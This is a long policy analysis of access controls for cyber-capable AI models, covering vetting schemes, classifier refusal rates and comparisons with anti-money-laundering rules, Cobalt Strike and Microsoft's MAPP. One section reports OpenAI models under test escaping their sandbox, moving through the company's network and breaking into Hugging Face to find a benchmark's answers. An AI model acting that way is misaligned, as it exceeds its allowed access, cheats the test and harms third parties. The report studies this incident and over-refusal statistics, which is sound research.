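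On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...*, 2026). The warning covers attempts as well as successful break-ins, so its incidents can't be added to the Japanese figures.

The British account matters most for choosing between the two policies, because it describes the models. Someone who uses an open model doesn't go through an access programme, and someone who buys resold access avoids the checks. The rise in attacks therefore isn't evidence that approved defenders became attackers. It also doesn't show that restricting Mythos failed, since there might have been more attacks, or worse ones, if everyone could have used it without safeguards.

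Removal also probably wouldn't have prevented most of these attacks. A developer of closed models can't remove anything from someone else's open model. Developers of open models could remove security knowledge from their own, but familiar attacks need only fairly ordinary skills, and Moonshot found that a model can learn much of its hacking ability from general programming. The rise in attacks had also begun before Moonshot released its partly weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October.

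Glasswing's partners mostly look for previously unknown flaws, whereas the attackers the British agency described were succeeding with known methods against poorly protected organisations. A hospital that hasn't installed last year's updates gains little from the discovery of another flaw. It may gain more from an ordinary model that helps its staff work out which updates to install.

### The PHP flaws

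Security researchers used models from OpenAI and Google to audit the code of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, and reported two critical flaws. Of the AI-assisted discoveries, this one seemed most likely to lead to disaster. PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026).

News of the discovery had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would attack before the fixes were in place. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes how the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. The discovery therefore disrupted even organisations that no attacker reached.

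By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, so working exploits existed. But nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). After the wp2shell patch in July, mass exploitation began in less than two days.

The difference may be because the PHP flaws were harder to exploit on ordinary websites than on decoys, or because the alarm persuaded administrators to update unusually quickly. Some intruders may also have got in without being noticed within five days. In late November, a month after the fixes, the British agency still described the attacks it was seeing as familiar. That makes it unlikely that the PHP flaws caused much of the autumn's rise, which had already started in September.

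The PHP case is a good example of what models with security knowledge can do for defenders. It is weaker evidence for verified access, because users without approval can also ask a model to review published source code. If the researchers used only ordinary access, the case supports letting everyone use models to find flaws and restricting the later steps. It would support access tiers only if the researchers needed approval to confirm the flaws.

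### How to tell whether defenders had a head start

Even a large number of findings can't show whether early access helped, because there is no comparison group and developers choose which successes to publish. Attackers might never have found those flaws, or defenders might have found them with a public model. The answer depends on the order of events for each flaw.

Suppose, with invented dates, that Mythos found a flaw on 20 April, the maintainer released a fix on 10 May, and nine in ten users had installed it by 1 August. If the first open-weight model that could find the flaw came out on 1 October, those users had the fix at least two months before then. If most users instead installed the fix only in December, attackers had two months to use the flaw. If a public model could already find the flaw in April, restricting Mythos did not help defenders in this case.

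Researchers could test this on real flaws. They would take the April versions of programs that Glasswing has since helped to repair and test open-weight models on them in order of release, with the same budget for each, recording which model first found each flaw and when that model was released. A model's training data might describe a repaired flaw, so the researchers would need flaws whose details became public only after that data was collected. Anthropic's dated hashes could help show when its own models found them.

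Organisations that joined Glasswing at different times could also be compared. The roughly 150 that joined in June, from 15 countries according to CyberScoop, had done similar work without Mythos for about two months after the first group got it. If both groups published how many serious flaws they fixed each month from January onwards, a rise in April for the first group and in June for the second would be good evidence that access caused it. The first group probably had more money and staff, but comparing each group with its own past would partly allow for that. Attacks on previously unknown flaws would be a better measure of harm, but there may be too few in two months to compare.

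Attacks after the head start ended should also help show whether restricting access worked. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 30 weeks after Glasswing began, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The model roughly matched Mythos 5 on three of AISI's practice networks. If restricted access had been holding attackers back, attacks on previously unknown flaws should increase from about then, but increase less in software that Glasswing's partners had already repaired. An equal increase in repaired and unrepaired software would suggest that defenders had wasted their head start, and no increase would suggest that attackers had never been short of capable models. Two days before the weights were published, 4,458 of the findings that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers still had no known patch.

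## Defenders who are refused, delayed or left out

Glasswing's results come from organisations that had access to the strongest models. The effect on defenders without access is harder to see, because those who give up after a blocked request seldom publish an account of it. Hugging Face did publish an account of blocked requests. During a break-in at the company in July 2026, commercial AI services blocked its investigators' requests, and they finished the work with a Chinese open-weight model.

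### The Hugging Face intrusion

The break-in started while OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models turn known flaws into working exploits (OpenAI, 2026). To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the usual classifiers and reduced the models' refusals. The models had no direct access to the internet, only to a server that fetched software packages for them. They found an unknown flaw in that server's software and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then looked for the benchmark's solutions at Hugging Face.

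Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a break-in at the company. The intruder used a malicious dataset to exploit two weaknesses in how the site processes data and run code on one of the company's machines. Over a weekend, the intruder collected passwords and keys and spread into several internal groups of servers. A monitoring system that uses a language model to sort alerts flagged the break-in. The staff then had to work out what the intruder had touched from a log of more than 17,000 events, some of them decoys.

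The company's staff first gave the log to "frontier models" through commercial services. The services' safeguards blocked it because it was full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". So the staff ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on their own machines. With it, they reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left the company's systems.

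Hugging Face did not learn until the following week that OpenAI was responsible for the attack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026). Hugging Face hasn't named the models whose safeguards hindered its investigators, so they may not have been OpenAI's. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its access programme after the attack, so the investigators would have been unapproved users, at least at OpenAI. The case therefore shows how safeguards affect a defender without approval, not that a reviewer refused one.

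Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models already handle. This is a good argument for log analysis, because an attacker who wanted the same analysis could have downloaded GLM-5.2. The block therefore protected almost nobody and got in the defenders' way. But the argument covers only what open models can do. In the British and American government tests that month, GLM-5.2 made much less progress through a simulated corporate break-in than the leading US models did, so the Hugging Face case gives no reason to unlock the later steps of a break-in for everyone.

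Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that responders can't have their tools "refusing to examine malicious payloads" or their accounts flagged during an incident. A flag could be worse than a refusal if the provider then suspends the account. Thomas Wolf, the company's chief science officer, wrote that defenders need near-frontier tools "within hours or even minutes". Both executives have a commercial interest in open models, but the company said in its disclosure that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

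Few organisations could have switched models as quickly as Hugging Face did. *The safety penalty*, from the network company Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, points out that Hugging Face's business is hosting open models. For other organisations, it suggests a gateway that detects a refusal and passes the request to a model the organisation controls, or a shared model that companies in one industry pay for. Talos also says the switch delayed Hugging Face's response, but Hugging Face mentions only the time it saved compared with doing the work by hand.

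SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises defenders not to assume that their response tools will work on real attack material. Defenders can easily check this in advance by giving the model the log of an old attack. Running a substitute model is harder. One reader of Hugging Face's disclosure asked whether a firm with little hardware could manage with a much smaller model, and another replied that four desktop AI computers were enough for GLM-5.2. A small firm would still need someone who could set them up. The law could also prevent firms from using such a substitute. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models at the time.

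### How often safeguards stop honest work

Anthropic's classifiers block some harmless work. According to The Stack, when the company re-released Fable 5 on 30 June with stronger safeguards, it said it had deliberately set them to trigger on some requests it knew were probably benign.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 shows how much safety classifiers can interrupt other work. Anthropic ran several models on FrontierBench, a set of 74 difficult command-line tasks. Each attempt at a task can involve many *calls*, or separate requests to the model. The classifiers stopped 42% of Fable 5's calls, affecting 26% of its attempts. They stopped 5% of Opus 5's calls, affecting 4% of its attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol never triggered a classifier.

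These figures show how often safeguards can interrupt work that mostly has nothing to do with hacking, so they are not false-refusal rates for security work. FrontierBench leans towards science and engineering, including computational biology, physics simulation and computer-aided design, and the biology classifiers may have caused some of the blocks.

The blocks also come in clusters. If each of Opus 5's calls had an independent 5% chance of being stopped, about 64% of attempts with 20 calls would have been blocked at least once, but only 4% of all attempts were. Most attempts ran without interruption, while the classifiers stopped a few repeatedly. An investigator with a log full of attack code is likely to be stopped repeatedly, even if the average block rate is low, because all of the work looks suspicious.

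Anthropic has reduced the problem since June. With Opus 5, it began letting everyone search source code for vulnerabilities, and it made the classifiers trigger less often on secure coding, patching and incident response. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* reports that Opus 5's cyber classifiers trigger about 85% less often than Fable 5's. They still block searches for flaws in compiled programs, a task more common among attackers than defenders. Malware is usually compiled, so an analyst taking it apart may trigger the same classifier.

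To measure blocks on defensive coding, Anthropic took real security conversations with two earlier models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Real conversations are better than invented requests, but the sample leaves out people who had stopped asking Claude for help after being refused.

The strongest public models tend to have the widest safety margins. Anthropic gave the later Fable 5.1 a wider margin because of its greater cyber ability, and expected its classifiers to keep blocking some benign requests. A defender without approval may therefore have to choose between using a weaker model and having requests often blocked on a stronger one.

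#### Independent tests

Outside testers reported very different refusal rates for the first version of Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, evaluators reported refusals on about 35% of tasks. But in *Claude Fable 5*, Compagna (2026) tested the model for the security company Endor Labs on 200 tasks that involved fixing real vulnerabilities and saw no refusals.

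The wording and type of work probably explain the difference. Compagna's tasks involved repairing existing code, and at least one description didn't mention that the flaw was a catalogued vulnerability, so many of the requests may have looked like ordinary programming. An answer also didn't guarantee a secure repair, since Fable 5's repairs passed the security tests on only 19% of the tasks.

A block can also be easy to miss. When Opus 4.8 answered in Fable 5's place, Anthropic's coding tool recorded the change in a separate log instead of in the answer. A defender who didn't check that log could mistake the weaker model's analysis of an attack for the stronger one's.

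*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also refused legitimate security operations in two or three runs out of five. The paper argues for specialised security models, and refusals are only part of its case. Removing the refusals alone wouldn't have made the general-purpose models in the study good at testing, because they found only 4–8% of the known flaws by themselves and no more than 19% with outside security tools.

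#### Saying that the work is authorised

The most detailed study of refusals, *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), used older models. It examined 2,390 prompts from defenders in a US college competition in which student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the prompts, counting answers too vague to use as refusals. They refused 43.8% of requests for help making systems more secure and 34.3% of requests for malware analysis.

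The models didn't refuse any log analysis. Hugging Face had a lot of trouble with the same task, using models two years newer. The students may have pasted in less attack code than Hugging Face did. If so, refusals depend more on what the user supplies than on the name of the task.

Students who said they were authorised were refused more often. The models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned the competition or the defending team, and 11.6% of the rest. Some of that gap could come from differences in what the students asked for, so the researchers rewrote the refused prompts without the claim of authorisation. The refusal rate on those tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. The models refused half of the prompts that mentioned authorisation and also contained a word such as "exploit" or "payload".

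Campbell and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to associate claims of authorisation with jailbreaks. That would be reasonable, since an attacker can make the same claims. It is a good argument for verified access, because a developer can attach the authorisation to the account, where the user can't invent it. Automated defenders would benefit most, because a program responding to an attack at night may stop when it is refused, whereas a person can rephrase the question.

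*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging the request instead of the person. A developer would weigh how much the answer contributes to an attack, how harmful the attack could be, how much the answer helps defenders, how often legitimate users ask for it, and how technically complex it is. Hugging Face's request would probably rate well, because the attack had already happened and its commands were in the log. An intruder could submit the log of a failed attack to learn what went wrong, but GLM-5.2 would have helped with that anyway. For a working exploit, the five ratings could be the same for an attacker and a penetration tester, so someone would still have to find out who was asking.

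### Who falls outside the rules

Approval can solve the authorisation problem only for people who can get it. A bug bounty hunter who works alone can't apply for Red Team Access or Daybreak Red. The lower tiers can also cost more than they seem to. Pro is the cheapest plan on which Anthropic offers its programme to individuals, but Pro subscribers must buy separate usage credits to use the Mythos models, so a researcher could pass every check and still be unable to afford them.

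The Team plan allows only Defense Access, so a small testing firm on that plan has to move to an Enterprise or developer account before it can apply for Red Team Access. A new firm may also lack the credentials that Red Team Access requires.

**Researchers who use pseudonyms** must either link their public record to their legal identity or apply without that record, because Anthropic asks applicants to make sure that the name on their evidence matches the person it is verifying. Many people in security publish under a pseudonym, some for good reason, such as a hostile government or a company that threatens to sue people who report flaws. Those who decide not to apply are not included in counts of refusals.

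**Students and people without accepted documents** can fail to qualify for reasons unrelated to their intentions. OpenAI's minimum age of 18 excludes a 17-year-old who finds bugs. A university can apply to Anthropic as an organisation and cover its students, but someone studying alone has to qualify as an individual. Anthropic's requirement for a physical government photo ID excludes refugees without papers and people whose only current ID is on a phone.

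**Defenders outside the United States** depend on access decisions made there. OpenAI accepts individuals only in regions where it offers the programme, so researchers elsewhere can't join, whatever their skill or evidence. Glasswing's expansion in June reached only 15 countries. Approved defenders can also lose access, as the US export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that month.

Anthropic lists government teams among Red Team applicants and doesn't require them to be American, so governments outside the US aren't formally excluded. But the US government helps review applications for Specialized Access, so many of these governments would rather test their most sensitive systems with a weaker model they can run themselves.

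### What approved users give up

Identity checks reduce privacy even for people who pass them. Somebody has to store the documents, and a list of people with access to exploit-writing models would interest both criminals and intelligence services. Unlike customers opening a bank account, applicants also have to describe the security testing they plan to do.

Data retention may matter more than the passport check to an organisation under attack, because its logs can contain customers' records, working passwords and details of flaws it hasn't fixed. A large company may already have an exemption from Anthropic's retention rule. An independent researcher is unlikely to get one, because the rules describe the exemption only for organisations.

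Some organisations decline to use a model if the provider would keep their data. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation of Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept its secret questions for 30 days. A hospital with patient data in its logs has a much stronger reason to refuse. Anthropic plans to let customers store the data in their own cloud instead, but this would help only organisations that have one.

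Retention reduces users' privacy, but it is part of what makes the lower tiers safe enough to open to thousands of people. A developer that let everyone opt out would have to rely much more on its first check of each applicant.

### How far the remedies reach

Both developers have answers to these complaints. They offer tiers for individuals, and Anthropic's Defense Access, which aims to make decisions within two days, now covers the kind of work that Hugging Face needed to do.

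Approval in two days is quick for a background check, but it can come too late during an attack. Hugging Face's intruder spread over a weekend, and the analysis took hours. A company that buys Claude through a cloud provider also waits about five business days after approval for the Mythos models. If it applied on a Monday and Anthropic approved it on Wednesday, it would get them around the following Wednesday. On most products, an administrator must then assign access to specific staff or workspaces. Anthropic warns that classifiers may still block work that the tier permits.

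Approval helps defenders only if they get it before they need it. Many small organisations hire a specialist firm to investigate break-ins, so approving those firms may be the best way to reach them. One approved firm can help hundreds of clients without any of them having to apply. The firm also needs approval for client work, so it too has to plan ahead. Developers could shorten the wait in an emergency by verifying organisations in advance and relaxing safeguards only when an administrator reports an incident.

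Reviews for Red Team Access are overrunning their two-week target. Anthropic blames high demand, but gives no figures for actual waits or for how many applicants it refuses, so outsiders can't tell whether the typical wait is three weeks or three months. A three-month wait would use up almost half of the lead that approved users have over people using open-weight models.

The other remedies mostly help people who maintain code:

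| Remedy | Company in the middle of an attack | Bug hunter with a pseudonym | Volunteer maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access or Daybreak Blue | Useful if approved beforehand | Only after giving the developer a legal identity | Available with a paid plan and ID |
| Source-code review without approval | Little help with attack logs | Helps find flaws, but not exploit them | Covers most everyday work |
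| Claude Security with Mythos 5 | Finds flaws in its code, on an Enterprise plan | Needs an Enterprise plan, and scans only code the user owns | Needs an Enterprise plan |
| OSS Scanner | Only for its open-source projects | No direct help | Free, but reports arrive unreviewed |
| Defender Advantage Fund | No help | No direct help | Indirect, through organisations that win grants |

In August, Anthropic launched the $35 million Defender Advantage Fund for open-source security. The fund is meant to pay for patching flaws in widely used projects, automating scans and repairs in ways that other projects can copy, and trying designs that prevent whole classes of attack. The money goes to organisations that help maintainers, starting with a few large pilot grants. If it were divided equally among the 680 projects that had received reports by November, each would get about $51,000.

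The fund pays in Claude credits, which do little to relieve maintainers' shortage of time unless a funded organisation uses the credits to produce well-tested patches. Credits also don't loosen the safeguards, so they don't help a maintainer whose requests the classifiers block.

Defenders can use scanning products without applying for access. Anthropic offers Claude Security's Mythos scans only to Enterprise customers, at its ordinary rates and with no extra subscription. It is also working with security companies to put Mythos 5 inside the alert and response tools that hospitals and utilities already use. This could help a hospital more than any individual tier. Such a tool would also have suited Hugging Face's problem better than a code scanner, as long as it accepted logs full of attack commands.

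### The burden of removal

In the screening example, vetting turns away 990 of 9,900 defenders, while perfect removal denies all 9,900 the model's security skills. Removal is fairer only in the sense that nobody gets an exemption. Nobody has to show a passport or wait for a reviewer, and a researcher who uses a pseudonym gets the same model as a bank.

Still, the 10% average can hide a lot of unfairness. Suppose that 900 of the 9,900 defenders are independent researchers, and that vetting wrongly refuses 60% of them but only 5% of the rest. It then refuses 540 independents and 450 others, the same total of 990 as before. If an independent researcher's discoveries are worth three times as much to the public as an average organisation's work, vetting loses about 18% of the defenders' total value instead of 10%. A developer that publishes only one overall approval rate could miss this, so it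 would need to report refusals and waiting times separately for individuals, small firms and applicants abroad.

Even with this correction, vetting keeps about 82% of the value, far more than perfect removal does. The correction matters more when comparing vetting with open access, because losing 18% of the value instead of 10% nearly doubles the damage an attacker must do before vetting is the better choice.

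Removing security knowledge would also have affected Hugging Face's fallback, GLM-5.2, which was useful because it could interpret the attack commands and its safeguards didn't block them. If Z.ai had weakened GLM-5.2 as lightly as Moonshot later weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model could probably still have read the log. A model filtered thoroughly enough to stop attackers might not have recognised what the intruder was doing. Filtered models can use text supplied to them, so the investigators could have given it reference material on each technique, but only after identifying the techniques themselves.

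## What earlier customer-vetting schemes achieved

The screening example assumed that vetting stops 90% of attackers and wrongly refuses 10% of defenders. The AI access programmes are too new, and publish too little, for anyone to replace those guesses with real figures. Banks, software sellers and governments have vetted customers for much longer, and researchers have tested some of their schemes.

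How well the results apply to AI depends on whether the customer can copy the product, and whether the supplier can take it back or watch how the customer uses it.

| What the customer gets | Can the customer copy it? | Can the supplier take it back? | Can the supplier see how the customer uses it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account | No | Yes, but not money that has already left | Yes, each payment |
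| Shell company | No, but another one costs little | Only the state can dissolve it | Hardly at all |
| Security-testing software | Yes, once somebody breaks the licence check | No, the seller can only stop updates | Hardly at all |
| Early details of a software flaw | Yes | No | No |
| Rented cloud servers | No | Yes | Partly |
| Hosted AI model | Only its answers | Yes, but not the answers | Yes, where the developer retains data |

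A user can keep and share an exploit that a model has written, so closing the user's account only prevents further help. In other respects, a hosted model is most like a bank account, and banking also has the best evidence on customer vetting.

### Know your customer

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standards against money laundering, and more than 180 countries have committed to them. Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, describe what these standards require. Banks must establish who holds each account and, if a company holds it, who owns that company. Casinos, lawyers, estate agents and the agents who set up companies have the same duty. To comply fully, a company agent must get a certified copy of a photo ID and keep it in case the police ask for it. Businesses are also supposed to examine risky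 customers more closely.

Company agents matter because they sell *shell companies*, which have no real business but can own property and hold bank accounts. If nobody recorded who controls such a company, an investigator can trace criminal money to it but no further.

In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether agents follow the rules. Posing as 21 invented consultants, they sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 agents in 182 countries. The consultants asked for help setting up a confidential company and asked which identity documents they would have to provide. Details of the emails varied at random. In the harmless version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway. Other versions suggested corruption or terrorism, or offered extra money for bending the rules.

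Of the agents who replied, 48% didn't ask for proper identification, and 22% didn't ask for any. The researchers ran a separate experiment on American agents, so these results for four of the customer profiles come almost entirely from other countries:

| Customer profile | Emails | Offered a company without ID | Asked for uncertified ID | Asked for certified ID | Refused | Didn't reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
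| Harmless | 1,118 | 8.7% | 16.5% | 18.9% | 11.1% | 44.9% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 8.9% | 14.0% | 15.2% | 8.4% | 53.6% |
| Terrorism risk | 425 | 5.4% | 11.1% | 15.3% | 10.1% | 58.1% |
| Offers extra money | 381 | 6.0% | 17.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 49.9% |

The agents were a little warier of possible terrorists, but they offered anonymous companies to apparently corrupt customers as often as to harmless ones. Findley and colleagues also say that agents were less likely to ask apparently corrupt customers for certified documents, but most of that difference comes from agents who didn't reply at all. Among those who did reply, about a third asked for certified documents whether or not the customer seemed corrupt. When customers offered extra money, fewer agents asked for certified documents, but the share who required no ID at all did not rise.

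More than 90% of the emails suggesting corruption failed to produce an offer of an anonymous company, which looks much like the 90% in the screening example. But over 90% of the harmless emails failed too, often because the agent didn't answer. When the researchers later asked the silent agents whether they were still in business, about nine in ten ignored that as well.

Suppose an AI developer's vetting were equally bad at telling customers apart, and admitted 9% of the 9,900 defenders and 9% of the 100 attackers. The programme would serve 891 defenders and 9 attackers. Removing the knowledge would then be better if the net harm per attacker exceeded 99v, the same threshold as for admitting everyone. A programme can therefore reject nearly all attackers without improving the ratio of defenders to attackers among its customers. If a developer reports only how many suspicious applicants it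 turned away, readers can't judge whether its vetting worked.

Customers could also improve their chances by emailing more agents. Outside the US, a customer would have needed an average of 12 emails to get one offer of an anonymous company. If each agent's answer were independent, 12 emails would have given a 65% chance of at least one offer, and 30 emails a 93% chance. AI developers have an advantage over company agents because only a few developers offer the strongest models. But they lose that advantage if customers can reapply often, or if another supplier resells access without vetting customers.

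#### Where the rules worked

Of the American agents who replied, 41.5% asked for no documents, compared with 16.5% in the international sample. Agents in tax havens were much stricter than those in developed countries. A customer would have needed about 25 emails to get an anonymous company in a tax haven, but only about eight in a developed country. No agent in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas offered an anonymous company.

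Findley and colleagues attribute the good results to regulating the agents themselves through licences, audits and penalties. Mentioning the international rules in an email had no clear effect. In the US, mentioning the tax authority reduced offers of anonymous companies from 11.1% to 7.6%, perhaps because agents took the threat of enforcement seriously. For AI, this suggests that outside audits of developers' checks could matter more than additional written rules.

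Allred and colleagues compared FATF's ratings of countries with the behaviour of agents there and found that the ratings were a poor guide to it. Ratings on the rule about identifying a company's real owner explained less than 4% of the variation in agents' behaviour, and ratings on two related rules explained almost none. The published rules of an AI access programme could be just as poor a guide to how its staff decide who gets access.

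The experiment covered only agents found through internet searches, and Allred and colleagues suspect that less visible agents follow the rules even less. The researchers also stopped once they had an answer, without buying the companies. That probably didn't distort the results much, because in an earlier study Sharman pursued 45 firms to the final step and none changed its requirements.

A second round in 2020 and 2021 found no improvement. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that the share of approaches that led to an offer without ID rose from 8.7% to 10%, while the share that led to a request for certified ID fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The two rounds used different lists of agents, so the small rise may not reflect a real change, but a decade of new rules had no visible benefit. One of those rules, adopted in Britain and elsewhere, made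 companies name their real owners in a public register. One British entry was for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven", as companies didn't have to prove that the names were real.

In *Banking bad?* (2024), Findley, Nielson and Sharman used real shell companies to ask banks for corporate accounts, sending more than 15,000 emails to 5,000 banks (*Replication Data for: Banking Bad?*). Despite facing closer supervision than company agents, the banks treated risky and harmless companies only slightly differently, and the amount of business on offer made no difference. The researchers suggest that banks follow routines instead of weighing each customer. Reviewers at an AI developer with thousands of applications may also come to check that each document is present without asking whether the applicant's story makes sense.

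Developers could commission a similar test of their own programmes. Testers would submit fictitious applications, some from plausible defenders and some with warning signs, to reviewers who didn't know which were fake. If 10 of 100 suspicious applicants got through, the true rate would probably be between 5% and 18%, which is precise enough to improve on the screening example. The testers would need the developer's cooperation because an applicant for a cyber-capable model has to supply documents, whereas Findley and colleagues only had to ask which ones an agent wanted.

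### How much criminal money the rules catch

These experiments measure whether businesses ask for documents, not whether asking reduces crime. Estimates suggest that authorities catch very little illicit money. UN News (2011) reports a UN estimate that criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009, and that authorities seized or froze much less than 1% of illicit flows. A paper by Ronald Pol, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), put the share at 0.1%, or about $3 billion of $3 trillion a year. Pol also estimated that compliance costs businesses more than $300 billion a year, about a hundred times what authorities recover.

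Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) cite estimates from 0.1% to 1.1%. The estimates vary this much partly because nobody can count hidden money directly. Even the highest is small, and total illicit finance doesn't seem to have fallen. El Khoury (2026) writes in *Dirty Money and Policy Gaps* that it still fits the old estimate of 2–5% of the world economy. That range is too wide to reveal moderate progress. If laundering fell from 4% to 3%, criminals would launder about a trillion dollars less each year, but the figures would both still be within that range.

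The dispute is mostly about deterrence, which an interception rate doesn't measure. Suppose the rules made laundering so expensive that half of all would-be criminals gave up. Authorities could still seize only 0.1% of the remaining money, and the rules would look useless by that measure. Judge and Kashyap (2024) acknowledge in *Anti-Money Laundering* that effectiveness is hard to measure, but conclude that the system is expensive and "seems far from effective".

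According to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025), Nazzari and Reuter's review found no evidence that anti-money-laundering laws had deterred laundering, and noted that rich countries had failed to adopt parts of the system they urged on others. But Nazzari and Reuter (2025), in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, also found evidence that the system helps authorities enforce the law against criminal enterprises. A bank that fails to stop a payment may still have a name and a record that investigators can use.

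That second function may work better for AI than the first. The police could still use the identity check to find an attacker who passed it, provided that the documents are genuine and the developer has kept the requests, but only after the victim has been harmed.

Governments are still changing the banking rules. According to The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026), the US Treasury is about to overhaul its anti-money-laundering system.

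### Cobalt Strike

Penetration testers use a program called Cobalt Strike to imitate an intruder who has already broken into a network. Its makers have vetted customers before selling them a licence, which makes it an earlier example of verified access to an attack tool. But customers receive a copy of the software, and copies have leaked to people who were not vetted.

The program Cobalt Strike dates from 2012, and the security company Fortra bought it in 2020. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* describes how criminals downloaded pirated versions from illegal marketplaces. Pirates had "cracked" these copies by removing the licence check. SecurityWeek's *Cobalt Strike Abuse Dropped 80% in Two Years* notes that cracked copies are usually older versions, and that both criminals and state-backed groups use them.

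Cracked copies did serious damage. In 2021, attackers used one against Ireland's public health service. Microsoft reports that they hijacked more than 80% of its IT system and forced the organisation of over 100,000 people offline. Over two years, hackers used cracked copies to try to infect roughly 1.5 million devices.

Fortra couldn't recall the cracked copies of Cobalt Strike, so it targeted the servers that criminals ran them on. It worked with Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a group through which healthcare organisations share warnings. On 31 March 2023, a US court allowed them to seize domain names and take down servers hosting the cracked copies, according to Vumetric's *Microsoft and Fortra crack down on malicious Cobalt Strike servers* (2023). Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* describes the operation as larger and more complex than the company's earlier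 ones, which were each aimed at the servers controlling one family of malware.

Police joined the effort in June 2024, when Britain's National Crime Agency led an international operation that took hundreds of illegal copies offline, according to Tenable. Europol helped coordinate the operation. ITPro reports that Fortra had seized more than 200 malicious domains by early 2025. Fortra says the number of unauthorised copies it observed in use had fallen by 80% in two years.

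If that figure is right, a determined campaign can recover much of the control a seller has lost. But Fortra did the counting itself and included only the copies it could see. Some criminals may have hidden their servers better or moved to another tool, so attacks may have fallen by less than the count did. The campaign also began 11 years after the program came out, and needed courts, police and several large companies.

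Fortra could trace misuse of Cobalt Strike more easily than a developer could trace misuse of a leaked AI model. An intruder who uses Cobalt Strike has to run a server that sends orders to the infected machines, and investigators can search the internet for such servers. Somebody who runs stolen model weights on private computers doesn't need one just to find flaws and write exploits. The developer might not even learn of the theft.

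The comparison with Cobalt Strike gives more reason to worry about model weights than about hosted access. A cracked copy of Cobalt Strike from 2020 still runs, but a stolen login to a hosted model stops working when the developer closes the account. Vetting still gave Cobalt Strike's paying customers a lead, because they got new versions while most criminals had old ones. Approved users of AI models have a similar lead over people who rely on open weights.

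### Microsoft's early warnings

The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) gives security companies details of flaws in Microsoft's products before the patches come out, so they can prepare defences. Members sign a non-disclosure agreement and typically get the information two weeks early, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Reportedly Cuts China's Early Access to Bug Disclosures, PoC Exploit Code*. Project Glasswing similarly gives selected defenders a head start.

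Microsoft has investigated leaks from the programme at least three times. In 2012 it expelled Hangzhou DPTech, a Chinese security company, for breaking its non-disclosure agreement. The next two cases did more damage, but it is less certain that a member was responsible. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, describes the same sequence in the 2021 attacks on the email server Exchange and the 2025 attacks on the document-sharing server SharePoint. Microsoft shared details of the flaws with MAPP members, attackers began using the flaws in the days before the patch, and Microsoft investigated whether a member had leaked the details. Groups based in China first spied on a few chosen targets, and then the attacks became indiscriminate.

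In the 2025 case, a researcher from the Vietnamese company Viettel demonstrated the main flaw at a hacking contest in May and won $100,000. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Probes MAPP Leak After Chinese Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws* dates the first probing to 7 July, hours after some MAPP members received details. The attacks compromised more than 400 organisations, including the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, according to Red Hot Cyber (2025).

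The timing is suspicious, especially because it happened twice, but it doesn't prove a leak. The attackers could have found the flaw themselves, or stolen the details from Microsoft, the contest or the researcher. A leak would also explain only the attackers' head start, since many victims were attacked later, when other groups had the exploit too.

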